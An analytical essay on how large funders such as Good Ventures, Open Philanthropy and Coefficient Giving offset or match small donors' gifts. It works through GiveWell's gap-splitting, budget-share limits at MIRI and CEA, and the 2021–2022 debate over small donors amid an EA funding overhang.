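The notes of the conversation include a compromise in which Good Ventures pays half the gap, waits, and then pays half of whatever remains. If the gap is $10 million and individuals give $3 million, Good Ventures pays $5 million and then another $1 million. If individuals give $4 million, the second payment falls to $500,000, so the offset rate is 0.5. In another version, Good Ventures tops the charity up to at least 80% of the gap. The first $3 million from individuals then adds nothing, because Good Ventures would have supplied it anyway, but anything beyond that adds its full amount, so an individual donor would have to guess how much the others would give.

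### Hoffman's criticism and Karnofsky's reply

All of these schemes except full funging could leave good charities short of money while Good Ventures held billions. Ben Hoffman, who blogs about effective altruism, argued against this in early 2017 in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. His longer series, *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, set out two claims that could justify leaving the charities short. The bold claim is that Good Ventures has better uses for the money than the top charities, in which case it should give them nothing, or at least much less. The mild claim is that its other uses are worse than the top charities but better than what other GiveWell donors would otherwise fund. In that case, Hoffman wrote, it should give the top charities as little as it can get away with.

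Hoffman found the approach needlessly adversarial, since individuals had not started withdrawing. He also thought Good Ventures' fair share was probably over 80%, given how much more money it had.

Karnofsky replied that splitting was meant to reach the result a friendly negotiation would have produced, had one been possible. He expected individual giving to grow, and thought half was within the range of a fair long-run share. For 2015, he argued that Open Philanthropy had thought its last dollar would be somewhat less valuable than a dollar to the top charities, but not much less. Fully funding those charities would have made its own money do slightly more good and other donors' money do less, and Open Philanthropy guessed that the loss would be larger than the gain.

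That guess depends on what the other donors would have done instead. Take the 2015 figures, and suppose a dollar to the top charities is worth 10 and a dollar that Good Ventures saves for later is worth 8. Filling all of *Y* would have cost the foundation another $44.4 million. Of this, $29.4 million would have gone to gaps that otherwise stayed open, gaining 2 per dollar, or 58.8 million in all. The other $15 million would have replaced gifts from individuals, who would have spent their money elsewhere:

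- If their alternatives were worth 2 per dollar, each replaced dollar loses 6. The loss is 90 million, and splitting is better.
- If their alternatives were worth 5 per dollar, the loss is 45 million, and full funding is better.

The two policies are equally good when the alternatives are worth about 4. If a dollar saved by Good Ventures is worth 9, the break-even value rises to about 7, so the case for splitting is stronger when the foundation has good uses for its money later. Karnofsky had told Cassidy that he thought the value lost by holding back a dollar was quite small.

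The calculation leaves out the growth in individual giving that GiveWell hoped for, which also favours splitting. But it may overstate the case for splitting by assuming that all the displaced money goes to the worse alternatives, when many donors might have followed GiveWell to its next recommendations. Maxwell Fritz, commenting under GiveWell's 2015 proposal, preferred that outcome, with Good Ventures filling the top gaps and the public getting a different list, even if it was harder to market.

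Hoffman also thought partial funding misled donors, who would see an open gap and assume that money was short. He suggested offering refunds to anyone who felt deceived. Karnofsky answered that GiveWell had openly explained why it was leaving the gap. He thought an ordinary donor would believe that their gift meant more bed nets would be delivered, and that this belief was about right. It was right for the year of the gift, but less so over several years if gaps carried over in the way Shulman described.

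Hoffman's most useful point for small funds was that several people he knew were reluctant to investigate a giving opportunity because they might interfere with Open Philanthropy's work. He asked it to publish lists of the opportunities it was investigating, had dropped or had rejected. Karnofsky declined, partly because people might count on support that never came, and said anyone who wanted to know should ask. A small fund that does not ask has to estimate *r* without knowing whether the dominant funder has ever looked at the project.

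### A set budget from late 2016

The formula lasted one year. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, recommended $50 million for the top charities. This was close to the previous year's figure but did not depend on the size of their funding gaps. Good Ventures now gave the charities a set budget that accounted for its other priorities. Splitting was still the default for the hardest coordination problems elsewhere.

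The main change was in Karnofsky's view of the last dollar. He imagined four ways Open Philanthropy might discover a use for billions of dollars, such as reducing risks from advanced AI, that was five times as good as the top charities. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Counting only those cases, a saved dollar would have an expected value of 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times that of a dollar given to the top charities now. Taken alone, this was a reason to give the top charities as little as possible. But Karnofsky called the estimate very tentative and did not want to cut their funding sharply based on a view that might soon change. He also wanted a significant share of the money to go to conventional charity.

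Karnofsky regretted spending most of his time on this decision working on coordination rather than on the value of the last dollar. His self-criticism seems fair, because the importance of the offset rate depends on *p* and *b*, and in 2016 he was not even sure which was larger.

The advantage for a small donor of a budget set in advance is that a gift to one of the top charities cannot reduce the total Good Ventures gives them, though it may change how the foundation divides that total. Money freed by a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation might go to SCI, for example, but it would stay among charities that GiveWell recommends.

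### The $1 billion allocation of 2026

By 2026, Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving and was setting its allocation to GiveWell by comparing its own funding bar with GiveWell's. In December 2025, it committed $175 million for 2026, an amount it thought would make the two bars roughly equal. In July 2026, it raised the allocation to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others, and wanted to fund good programmes now and help charities grow enough to absorb that money.

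It called the increase a one-off surge. Four months later, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028.

Equalising the bars brings back a form of funging. If other donors give GiveWell more, it can fund more programmes and lower its bar, which gives Coefficient Giving a reason to move money to its other global health work. If they give less, Coefficient Giving has a reason to send GiveWell more. Coefficient Giving says it will consider raising its own bar or reallocating money to GiveWell if GiveWell's bar stays higher. It does not say how quickly it would respond, so the offset rate is unknown.

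A donor who accepts both organisations' estimates can lose at most a quarter of a gift's value to offsetting. GiveWell's published bar was 6 times its benchmark after the cut earlier in the year, and Coefficient Giving put its own new bar at roughly 4.5 in the same units. A marginal dollar to GiveWell is therefore worth 6 with no offset, 5.25 with half and 4.5 with full offset. A donor who sees little value in Coefficient Giving's other global health grants, which include riskier work on policy and scientific research, could lose much more.

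Coefficient Giving told other donors that GiveWell's marginal grants would be less cost-effective than in recent years, and that it was "perfectly rational" to move some money elsewhere in response. But it thought donors should not overreact. It still saw a strong case for giving to GiveWell now rather than waiting a year, and said the news was no reason to switch between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving's own global health areas.

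In 2015, GiveWell worried that a very large grant would leave it with nothing good to offer individual donors. It now has a larger research team and plans to keep expanding. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) says that GiveWell's needs still far exceed the money it expects to raise, and that GiveWell will tell donors if it thinks they have more effective options. Reid also expects GiveWell to find far more good programmes than it can pay for, even with the new commitments.

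However, finding and approving those programmes takes time. By the end of November 2026, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants that year, for about $373 million, so well over half of the $1 billion had apparently not yet been paid out. Some of that gap may be due to a delay between recommendation and payment. But if GiveWell was short of grants ready to fund, money from other donors in 2026 may also have gone unspent for a time.

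## Open Philanthropy's reluctance to be most of a grantee's budget, 2017–2021

GiveWell's 2015 formula had Good Ventures pay half so that individual donors would keep giving. Open Philanthropy also preferred to provide about half the budget of organisations it funded directly, but mainly because it did not want them to depend on it. Muehlhauser wrote in *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking* (2 March 2017) that Open Philanthropy typically avoided providing more than 50% of an organisation's funding, because the total would then be "fragile". This kind of preference is a *budget-share limit*.

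The statement appeared in a list of problems that Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to study, and it described a habit more than a rule. Open Philanthropy had sometimes kept to the limit by giving a grantee as much as all its other donors combined. Muehlhauser wondered whether this gave those donors bad incentives.

Open Philanthropy had other reasons to leave part of a budget unfunded. Karnofsky wrote in late 2016 that if Open Philanthropy became known for closing every good funding gap, other donors would learn to avoid the causes it liked. Toner added in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that funding only part of a request was a way to find out whether the project would otherwise have gone without money.

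### Half of MIRI's budget

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that does mathematical research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy said it now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's annual budget. The year before, it had given only $500,000, partly because it found MIRI's technical work hard to judge and partly because a large grant might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but a machine learning researcher it trusted had since strongly praised one of MIRI's results. It had also made more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would stand out less.

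MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy chose $1.25 million a year because it was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend in 2018–2020, which implies an estimate of $2.5 million a year. The larger grant also depended on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy was open to giving more, but only if MIRI could use it, the extra work looked valuable enough, and outside donors gave enough to keep Open Philanthropy's share at or below half.

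A gift to MIRI that winter probably brought in nothing from Open Philanthropy, though a donor who noticed only the last of these conditions might have expected it to bring in an equal amount. MIRI's December fundraiser raised about $2.5 million, including some matching money from another source (MIRI, 2017). That was twice Open Philanthropy's annual payment of $1.25 million, which would cover about 45% of the $2.8 million MIRI expected to spend in 2018 and 36% of the $3.5 million it expected to spend in 2019. Open Philanthropy could therefore have given more without exceeding half of MIRI's budget.

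MIRI's growth depended mainly on how many good researchers and engineers it could hire. MIRI suggested that year might be a better time than usual for its long-time supporters to consider other projects, though it didn't know of any where an extra dollar would do more good.

### The arithmetic of a limit

Let *s* be the largest share of a project's budget that the dominant funder will supply, and let *O* be the amount that everyone else gives. If nothing but the limit holds the dominant funder back, its gift *D* is *s*(*D* + *O*), which rearranges to

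*D* = *O* × *s*/(1 − *s*).

Each extra dollar from outside therefore brings in *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars from the dominant funder. In the earlier notation the offset rate *r* is −*s*/(1 − *s*), and an outside dollar is worth *p* + (*p* − *b*)*s*/(1 − *s*). With *p* = 10 and *b* = 8 as before:

| Limit | Extra money from the dominant funder | Project's gain | Value per outside dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
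| One half | $1 | $2 | 12 |
| Two thirds | $2 | $3 | 14 |
| Three quarters | $3 | $4 | 16 |
| 95% | $19 | $20 | 48 |

If the dominant funder will supply at most two thirds of a budget, each outside $1 brings in $2 from that funder, so the project gets three times the outside gift. But the gift is worth only 1.4 times as much as an unmatched one, because the dominant funder's $2 would have done nearly as much good elsewhere. The figures in the last row are unlikely to apply in practice, because a funder willing to supply 95% of a budget would probably pay the rest if nobody else did.

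The multiplier also stops once the project has all the money it can use. Suppose a charity can use $1 million, and the dominant funder will fill whatever gap it finds as long as it does not pay more than half of the total:

| Others give | Dominant funder gives | Charity's total | Gain from the others' last $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
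| $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The offset rate is −1 until outside donors have given $500,000, and 1 after that. A looser limit gives them a bigger multiplier over a shorter range. If the limit were two thirds, each outside dollar would bring in $2, but only until outside donors had given about $333,000.

If the dominant funder has already fixed its grant for several years, as Open Philanthropy had with MIRI, the offset rate is zero at least until the grant comes up for renewal.

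### Giving early or waiting

The table also shows why Muehlhauser worried about incentives. He thought some donors might "front-run" Open Philanthropy by giving early so that it had more to match, while others might hold off to make the funding gap look larger.

Suppose the charity in the table has $300,000 from other donors, and one more donor has $200,000 to give. If this donor gives before Open Philanthropy decides, Open Philanthropy matches $500,000 and the charity gets its full $1 million. If the donor gives afterwards, Open Philanthropy has matched only $300,000, and the charity gets $800,000. The donor therefore has a reason to give early.

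Now suppose the others have already given $500,000. If the donor waits, Open Philanthropy pays the other $500,000, and the donor can spend the $200,000 on something else. If the donor gives first, Open Philanthropy pays only $300,000 and can spend the $200,000 it saves elsewhere. So the best time to give depends on how much the charity has raised and how much it can use. The charity and Open Philanthropy are likely to know both figures, but members of the public usually won't.

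Giving first can still serve a donor's goals if Open Philanthropy's other grants are good by that donor's standards. Open Philanthropy reasoned this way about its own money in March 2017, when it gave $2.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism community. According to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* (2017), most of CEA's other funders were individuals with fairly similar values, so Open Philanthropy was less worried than usual that its money would replace theirs.

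Open Philanthropy still expected its grant to replace some money from other donors. It planned to renew the grant at between $1.25 million and $2.5 million, while staying below half of CEA's budget. If it gave the full $2.5 million again, it estimated that $3.125 million of the $5 million total would go into higher spending over two years. The other $1.875 million, or 37.5%, would make up for reduced fundraising from other donors and build up reserves. Open Philanthropy did not estimate how much would go to each, so its figures imply crowding-out of at most 37.5%. Andreoni and Payne found a similar mechanism, in which a charity that wins a large grant asks other people for less.

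### Grantees above half

Even in 2017, Open Philanthropy was often above its usual limit. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that its grant made up 54% of the 2016 income of the Alliance for Safety and Justice, a criminal justice group. In its 2017 suggestions for individual donors, Open Philanthropy said it provided about 75% of the budget of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity think tank. It had left some of the centre's funding gap unfilled because it thought the centre would be stronger with more funders. It also said that when it found a gap it wanted to fill, it often filled all of it with one grant.

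The limit had more effect on Compassion in World Farming USA, an animal welfare group that spent about $600,000 a year. Open Philanthropy had given it $550,000 over two years, or roughly 46% of its spending at that rate. Lewis Bollard, who handled the grant, expected to recommend more over time but did not want any group to be "overwhelmingly dependent" on Open Philanthropy, so an outside gift might have drawn in more money. Bollard thought small donors could make a bigger difference to a group of that size, especially as it needed a broader donor base to grow.

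From 2019, a committee of staff and outside advisers set the size of grants to several of the largest effective altruist grantees. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, each member proposed how to divide a set budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. This procedure did not automatically match other funders' grants, so a member who saw that a small fund had just supported MIRI could reasonably propose giving MIRI less and another grantee more.

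The committee set MIRI's next two grants. The first, in 2019, was for $2.65 million over two years, including a top-up that November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). The second, in 2020, was for $7.7 million over two years. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. That implies budgets of about $7.3 million a year. If other donors covered the remaining $2.9 million a year, a strict 50% limit would have held Open Philanthropy to the same amount, about $1.5 million a year less than it gave.

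MIRI credited $1.46 million of the 2020 grant to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to fund some grants jointly with Open Philanthropy. According to an update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019), Open Philanthropy dropped the plan after Delo faced legal charges. Moskovitz and Tuna, Open Philanthropy's usual funders, paid instead, and MIRI received the same amount.

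If Delo had paid, his money would have saved Moskovitz and Tuna $1.46 million without adding anything to MIRI's budget. It would also have lowered their share of the budget to about 50%, though that could be a coincidence. When Delo dropped out, Open Philanthropy let its share rise to 60% and did not cut the grant.

### Karnofsky's correction

In August 2021, a listener to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy, asked whether the 50% limit still applied. Karnofsky answered in *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an episode released on 26 August, that it had "always just been a nervousness thing". He said Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of the budget of many effective altruist organisations, and sometimes 95%. He had seen people online treat its nervousness as a strict rule against ever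 going above half, under which each outside dollar would bring in another from Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy was partly to blame for the misunderstanding. Muehlhauser had written "typically avoid", and the write-ups of the 2017 grants to MIRI and CEA both mentioned half of the budget. Anyone reading those documents could reasonably have expected a firmer limit than the one Karnofsky described. But the Center for Health Security's 75% was public by the end of that year, which showed that the limit was not absolute.

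Karnofsky also described "fair-share" calculations. Open Philanthropy sometimes estimated how much money donors concerned with the long-term future had available for an organisation, worked out what fraction of that money was its own, and paid that fraction. The fraction had often been closer to two thirds than to half.

Suppose Open Philanthropy has $200 million of the $300 million available and a charity has a $900,000 gap. Open Philanthropy's fair share is two thirds of the gap, or $600,000. If it pays that amount whether the other donors give $100,000 or $300,000, the offset rate is zero, as with GiveWell's split in 2015. Each outside dollar brings in $2 only if Open Philanthropy also refuses to let its share of the money actually raised go above two thirds.

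A fair share also shrinks when other donors appear. If another donor with $100 million takes an interest in the same field, Open Philanthropy has half of the available money. Its share of the gap falls to $450,000, so the charity loses $150,000 before the new donor gives it anything.

If Open Philanthropy treats its fair share as a ceiling as well, a gift can even leave the charity worse off:

- With $300,000 from other donors and a ceiling of two thirds, Open Philanthropy gives $600,000 and the total is $900,000.
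- If the new donor gives $100,000 and the ceiling falls to one half, Open Philanthropy gives $400,000 and the total is $800,000.

Karnofsky thought Open Philanthropy's fair share might fall a lot in the future, though he did not discuss this effect. A very large new funder could cause such a fall, but a small fund is unlikely to, since a $50,000 grant hardly changes how much money is available to the field.

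### A multiplier below one to one

Karnofsky told donors that giving to these organisations had some multiplier, but he gave no number and did not think it was one-to-one. A multiplier between zero and one would make sense if Open Philanthropy responded differently to different grantees, or if it gradually became more reluctant as its share of a grantee's budget rose.

Suppose a small fund knows only that Open Philanthropy also supports a project. It guesses that there is a 40% chance that a limit of one half is binding, a 40% chance that Open Philanthropy has fixed its grant, and a 20% chance that it will simply fill whatever gap is left. The expected offset rate is

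0.4 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2.

An outside dollar then brings in an average of 20 cents from Open Philanthropy. With *p* = 10 and *b* = 8, the outside dollar is worth 10.4, compared with 10 if Open Philanthropy does not respond. The probabilities are invented, but the gain could not be large with *p* and *b* this close, since even a guaranteed one-to-one match would add only 2.

### Independence from the largest funder

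The formula leaves out the benefit Karnofsky stressed most, having more than one funder. He said a grantee that depends on Open Philanthropy may be afraid to annoy it, because the grantee has no other fundraising base and doesn't know what would happen if the money stopped. The grantee also answers to only one group of people. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, thought such a funder would become something like a line manager, but would probably know less about the work than the people doing it.

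A small fund's gift can make a group less dependent on Open Philanthropy even when Open Philanthropy offsets all of it. Suppose a group gets $950,000 of its $1 million budget from Open Philanthropy. If a small fund gives $50,000 and Open Philanthropy cuts its grant by the same amount, the group can't do any more work than before, but its dependence falls from 95% to 90%. The gain is small because the group still could not survive a quarrel with Open Philanthropy. In 2020, when MIRI announced its $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy, it also announced $100,000 from the LTFF, which was less than 1% of its predicted spending over two years.

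The new money also has to come from someone who decides independently. In 2017, Nick Beckstead managed the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, where he had investigated the grant to CEA. A grantee supported by both would nominally have had two funders, but it would still have needed to satisfy the same person.

Having more donors does not guarantee more scrutiny. Open Philanthropy admitted in 2019 that it was giving its largest effective altruist grantees less oversight than it wanted, considering how much of their funding it provided. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated those grantees. If donors give because they assume Open Philanthropy has vetted a grantee, they diversify its income without adding scrutiny.

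Half is in any case an arbitrary place to draw the line. An organisation that loses half its income will probably have to lay people off, and it may lose other donors who took the large grant as a sign of quality. MIRI had more direct protection against a sudden loss in its three-year grant and its aim of holding enough reserves for a year and a half, though neither would have made it much freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy when the grant came up for renewal. (By 2025, some grantees had set their own targets for how much to raise elsewhere.)

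A strict limit would also have left organisations with few other donors short of money. If Open Philanthropy thought a new group could use $1 million and other donors gave it $100,000 in total, a limit of one half would have kept the group to $200,000. GiveWell had objected to matching in 2015 for a similar reason. Open Philanthropy avoided this shortfall by sometimes paying 95% of a group's budget, and accepted that the group would depend on it. As a result, outside donors had a much smaller multiplier than the 50% figure suggested.

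## Whether small donors still mattered when money was plentiful, 2021–2022

In July 2021, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd estimated in *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy accounted for $22.5 billion of this and the FTX team for $16.5 billion. The total had been around $10 billion in 2015, before FTX existed. Todd warned that the new figure could be off by $10 billion and that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value.

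Donors were giving away about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of what they had committed. That percentage understates their pace, because the spending estimate dated from early 2020 and much of the wealth was newer. In early 2020, Todd thought that longtermists, donors who focus on humanity's long-term future and treat AI safety as a main cause, were giving closer to 3% a year.

Todd called the surplus a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with what 80,000 Hours described as semi-made-up numbers. In 2015, employing 30% of 2,500 committed people at $100,000 each would have cost $75 million a year, while $10 billion could yield $200 million a year indefinitely. In 2021, employing 30% of 7,500 people would cost $225 million a year, while $50 billion could yield $1 billion. On these numbers, the yearly surplus had grown from $125 million to $775 million. Todd thought there was now a shortage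 of people who could think up, run or evaluate large projects. He thought one more such person was typically worth more than a donor giving $3 million a year, and often more than one giving $10 million.

### Two questions for small donors

Todd disputed many people's conclusion that small gifts no longer did much. He argued in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* that a gift to a project Open Philanthropy supports either enlarges the project's budget or frees money for another grant of about the same value. The blogger Applied Divinity Studies replied in November 2021 that small donors should ask of any project why they should think it is good if Open Philanthropy doesn't fund it, and why it needs more money if Open Philanthropy does.

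The first question makes sense only if good ideas reach Open Philanthropy. The blogger Applied Divinity Studies conceded that the funder's staff cannot know everything, but argued that people with a promising idea can tell them about it. The blogger would respond to such an idea by writing about it publicly rather than donating.

Todd and Applied Divinity Studies argued about the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which had a $3.5 billion programme to develop vaccines against future pandemics. Todd had said longtermists could usefully spend another $1 billion there if they ran out of better options. Applied Divinity Studies asked why Open Philanthropy wasn't already funding it. Todd answered that Open Philanthropy expected to find opportunities 10 to 100 times as cost-effective in the coming years. CEPI was below Open Philanthropy's bar for funding but still had some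 value.

That answers the question for CEPI but gives a small donor little reason to choose it. A rejection by Open Philanthropy is some evidence against a project, at least for a donor with similar values. The question matters much less when nobody at Open Philanthropy has heard of the project, and the two writers mostly agreed about such cases. Applied Divinity Studies recommended funding individuals whose work the donor knows, and pointed out that processing a $500 grant isn't worth a large foundation's time. Todd also suggested paying for a friend's career change, supporting political campaigns that cannot take more than $5,000 from one person, and exploring problems that no grantmaker specialises in.

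### Three ways a large funder might behave

The answer to the second question depends on what Open Philanthropy does with the money it saves. Applied Divinity Studies considered three possibilities: Open Philanthropy spends a fixed amount each year, funds everything above a fixed bar, or funds every excellent project its staff have time to evaluate. Suppose a project is worth 10 per dollar and the funder would otherwise pay for it in full, so the offset rate is 1. Suppose also that the funder's next-best use of the money is worth 8 per dollar. As before, *s* is the share of value that remains if the money has to be spent later.

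| Limit on the funder's spending | What happens to the freed dollar | Value of the small donor's dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly budget | The funder spends it this year on the next-best project | 8 |
| Fixed bar | It stays invested, because everything above the bar already has its money | 8*s*, or 0 if the funder never spends it |
| Staff time | It stays invested until staff find another good project | 8*s*, or 0 if they never do |

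With a fixed budget, the funder works down a ranked list of projects until the money runs out. If a small donor gives $50,000 to a project near the top, the funder can spend $50,000 more further down, so the gift is worth as much as the projects just below the old cutoff. Applied Divinity Studies accepted that Todd's argument works in this case, but doubted that the budget was what limited grants at an organisation spending so little of its capital.

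Townsend (2022), in *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective*, reports that Open Philanthropy planned to give GiveWell's global health charities about $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023, and that modest changes in small donors' giving would not affect the amount. A small gift therefore added its full value to the money available to those charities as a group. However, the gift might not do any good right away. Open Philanthropy had increased its grants so much in 2021 that GiveWell carried $110 million forward, and the donors who gave that money had to wait for GiveWell to spend it.

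A fixed bar is much worse for small donors. If Open Philanthropy has already funded everything above the bar, saving it $50,000 leads to no new grant. Todd thought this description was the closest of the three, but wrong to treat the bar as fixed. Most large donors intend to give away a certain amount eventually, so they set the bar by what they expect their last dollar to achieve. When more money arrives, they lower the bar, though this may take several years.

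Todd illustrated the timing with a large donor who has $10 billion and plans to give $1 billion a year for ten years. Small donors then turn up with $1 billion between them. If they give it all in the first year, the large donor should cut its own gift that year to $100 million and give $1.1 billion in each of the other nine. The offset rate is 0.9 in the first year, but over the decade total giving rises from $10 billion to $11 billion. A bar that adjusts in this way is really a fixed budget spread over a longer period. The small donors lose little as long as the large donor does eventually adjust and the later grants are as good. (Offsetting through unfilled gaps, as in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging*, is also invisible to anyone who looks at only one year.)

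Applied Divinity Studies found it most plausible that Open Philanthropy was limited by staff time, and thought this made the case for gifts to existing grantees just as weak. If Open Philanthropy is short of evaluators rather than money, giving it more money changes nothing for now. A gift to a project it hasn't evaluated adds to that project's budget, but if Open Philanthropy would have approved the project a year later, the gift only gets it funded a year earlier.

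A small donor could still help by saving Open Philanthropy staff time. One commenter under Todd's article thought this unlikely, since Open Philanthropy usually supplied most of a grantee's budget and would have to evaluate the grantee anyway. That is right for a $1,000 top-up, but less obviously so for a small fund that handles a $50,000 application itself, so that nobody at Open Philanthropy has to read it.

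Limited staff time cannot fully explain the slow spending, because giving more to a charity the funder already knows well takes hardly any research. Todd said donors were waiting because they expected better opportunities as the field grew and they hired more grantmakers, although ideally they would already be spending perhaps 5% of their capital a year. Another commenter found it implausible that waiting made sense for AI risk, arguing that private spending on AI research had grown by 27% a year since 2015 and that safety research was surely not becoming ten times easier every few years. The reply was that the well-vetted AI safety groups were not short of money, while the others might do more harm than good.

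If that reply was accurate, AI safety in 2021 was closest to the staff-time case. A small donor could then do a good deal by finding and vetting someone Open Philanthropy had missed, but little by giving more money to a group it already supported.

### A second large donor and diminishing returns

Todd supported the case for small gifts with a toy model that uses invented values to illustrate how much good longtermist money does as the total grows.

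| Longtermist spending | Value per dollar |
|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 1,000 |
| Next $10 billion | 100 |
| Next $100 billion | 10 |
| Next $1,000 billion | 2 |

Donors with $10 billion fund all of the first row and $9 billion of the second. That produces 1,000 billion plus 900 billion units of value, an average of 190 per dollar. If small donors add $1 million, it funds work in the second row and produces 100 units per dollar. It produces 100 even if they give it to a first-row project, because the large donors would have funded that project anyway and can now spend the money in the second row. A small donor would produce the full 1,000 only by funding a first-row project that everyone else had missed.

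If another large donor arrives with $10 billion, the first $1 billion finishes the second row at 100 per dollar, and the other $9 billion achieves 10 per dollar. The average is 19 per dollar, a tenth of what the original $10 billion achieved but still worth having.

Todd wanted to show that extra money still does good, though at a falling rate, rather than almost none. But FTX's founders had just become a second large donor, and in Todd's model such a donor can greatly reduce the value of small gifts. Once the second $10 billion is in place, the next $1 million does 10 units of good per dollar instead of 100.

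The tenfold drop comes partly from the model's sharp steps. Todd said the real curve was smooth and probably close to logarithmic. On a logarithmic curve, the value of a further dollar is inversely proportional to the total donors have, so it halves when the total doubles. Growth from $10 billion to $46 billion, as happened between 2015 and 2021, would cut it by 78%.

Todd did not think returns had fallen nearly that far, because the field keeps finding new things to fund. Open Philanthropy expected the marginal grant in global health to fall from about 10 times the value of a cash transfer to about 7 times, a drop of 30%. There was no comparable estimate for longtermist work, but Todd, who knew the field well, had the impression from recent LTFF grants that the bar had come down only a little, since even the worst of them looked pretty good. Todd also argued that new money lowers the value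 of a further dollar only if donors hadn't already expected it.

The commenter who had doubted that gifts save staff time also thought returns could drop sharply. A research organisation might already have hired everyone worth hiring, or everyone its managers could supervise, so another 1% of income would buy very little. Todd replied that an organisation can nearly always find some use for 1% more, and that the relevant margin was the whole community's spending, which was about $400 million a year. The commenter accepted this for global health but not for fields where most of the money goes on salaries.

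Both could be right. The value of extra money may well drop sharply once one lab reaches a certain budget, but decline only gradually across the whole field. Even so, a donation to that lab helps the wider field only if somebody spends the freed money elsewhere in it, which Applied Divinity Studies doubted would happen.

Some of the disagreement was about what to compare a donation with. Applied Divinity Studies said that readers had better uses for their time than earning money to give away, and Todd agreed. Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, compared gifts with what donors would otherwise buy for themselves. On that comparison, a gift that saves a life for $5,000 is very good even if a suitable person could do far more good by changing jobs. That seems a fair defence of giving, but it doesn't help a donor choose between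 a project Open Philanthropy supports and one it has never seen.

### Money that may never be spent

The dispute over the freed money is about the size of *s*. Todd's argument works only if *s* is near 1, while Applied Divinity Studies thought it was near 0. For global health money, the post *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* estimated it at about 0.55, or 0.35 for a donor who expects AGI sooner.

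The model makes other strong assumptions besides a fixed spending rate and money being useless after AGI. It assumes that the large funder fills the project's funding gap completely, so the offset rate is 1. It also assumes that the large funder only funds projects as good as this one, and that the same opportunities come up every year.

Open Philanthropy wrote in July 2022 that its best strategy for work like GiveWell's was to spend 8–10% of the relevant assets each year. It estimated that it had been spending about 2–5% a year and gave itself a 20% chance of reaching the target. If AGI arrives in ten years, *s* is 0.2 at a spending rate of 2%, 0.5 at 5% and 0.9 at 9%.

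The 0.55 is an average over many possible spending rates and arrival dates, using forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus. GiveWell's recommendations were about 7 to 8 times as good as cash transfers at the time, so a fully offset gift to one of them would be worth about 4 times as much as cash. A programme worth 5 times as much as cash, which Open Philanthropy would not fund, would be the better choice.

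One reader objected that AGI might not transform the world at once, which would give the funder time to spend the rest. The post's author replied with an extra term. Let *q* be the chance of a slow transition and *c* the value of projects available during it, as a fraction of today's. The gift then keeps

*s* + (1 − *s*)*qc*

of its value. With *s* = 0.55, *q* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.3, the extra term is 0.45 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.05, which is close to the increase the author found. (The value of *c* here is only illustrative.)

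The result assumes a fixed spending rate, which is hardest to believe in AI safety, where the donors are the people most likely to expect AGI soon. At the 3% a year that Todd had once estimated for longtermists, *s* would be 0.3 after ten years. But a funder that worries about AI has an obvious reason to spend faster as AGI approaches, and it might find better projects then than it can now. It might also wait too long, since training researchers takes more than a few months.

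Even when *s* is low, a gift to CEPI compares poorly with a fully offset gift. Todd thought large, easily expanded programmes like CEPI were 10 to 100 times less effective than the best longtermist projects. If freed money would eventually go to projects 10 times as effective as CEPI, a gift to CEPI would do more good than a fully offset gift only if *s* were below 0.1. If those projects were 100 times as effective, *s* would have to be below 0.01.

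### The Future Fund's first months

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with plans to give at least $100 million that year and, in principle, up to $1 billion. Todd had estimated everyone's combined giving at $420 million. Nick Beckstead, the former Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had once managed the LTFF, led the fund's team of four as chief executive.

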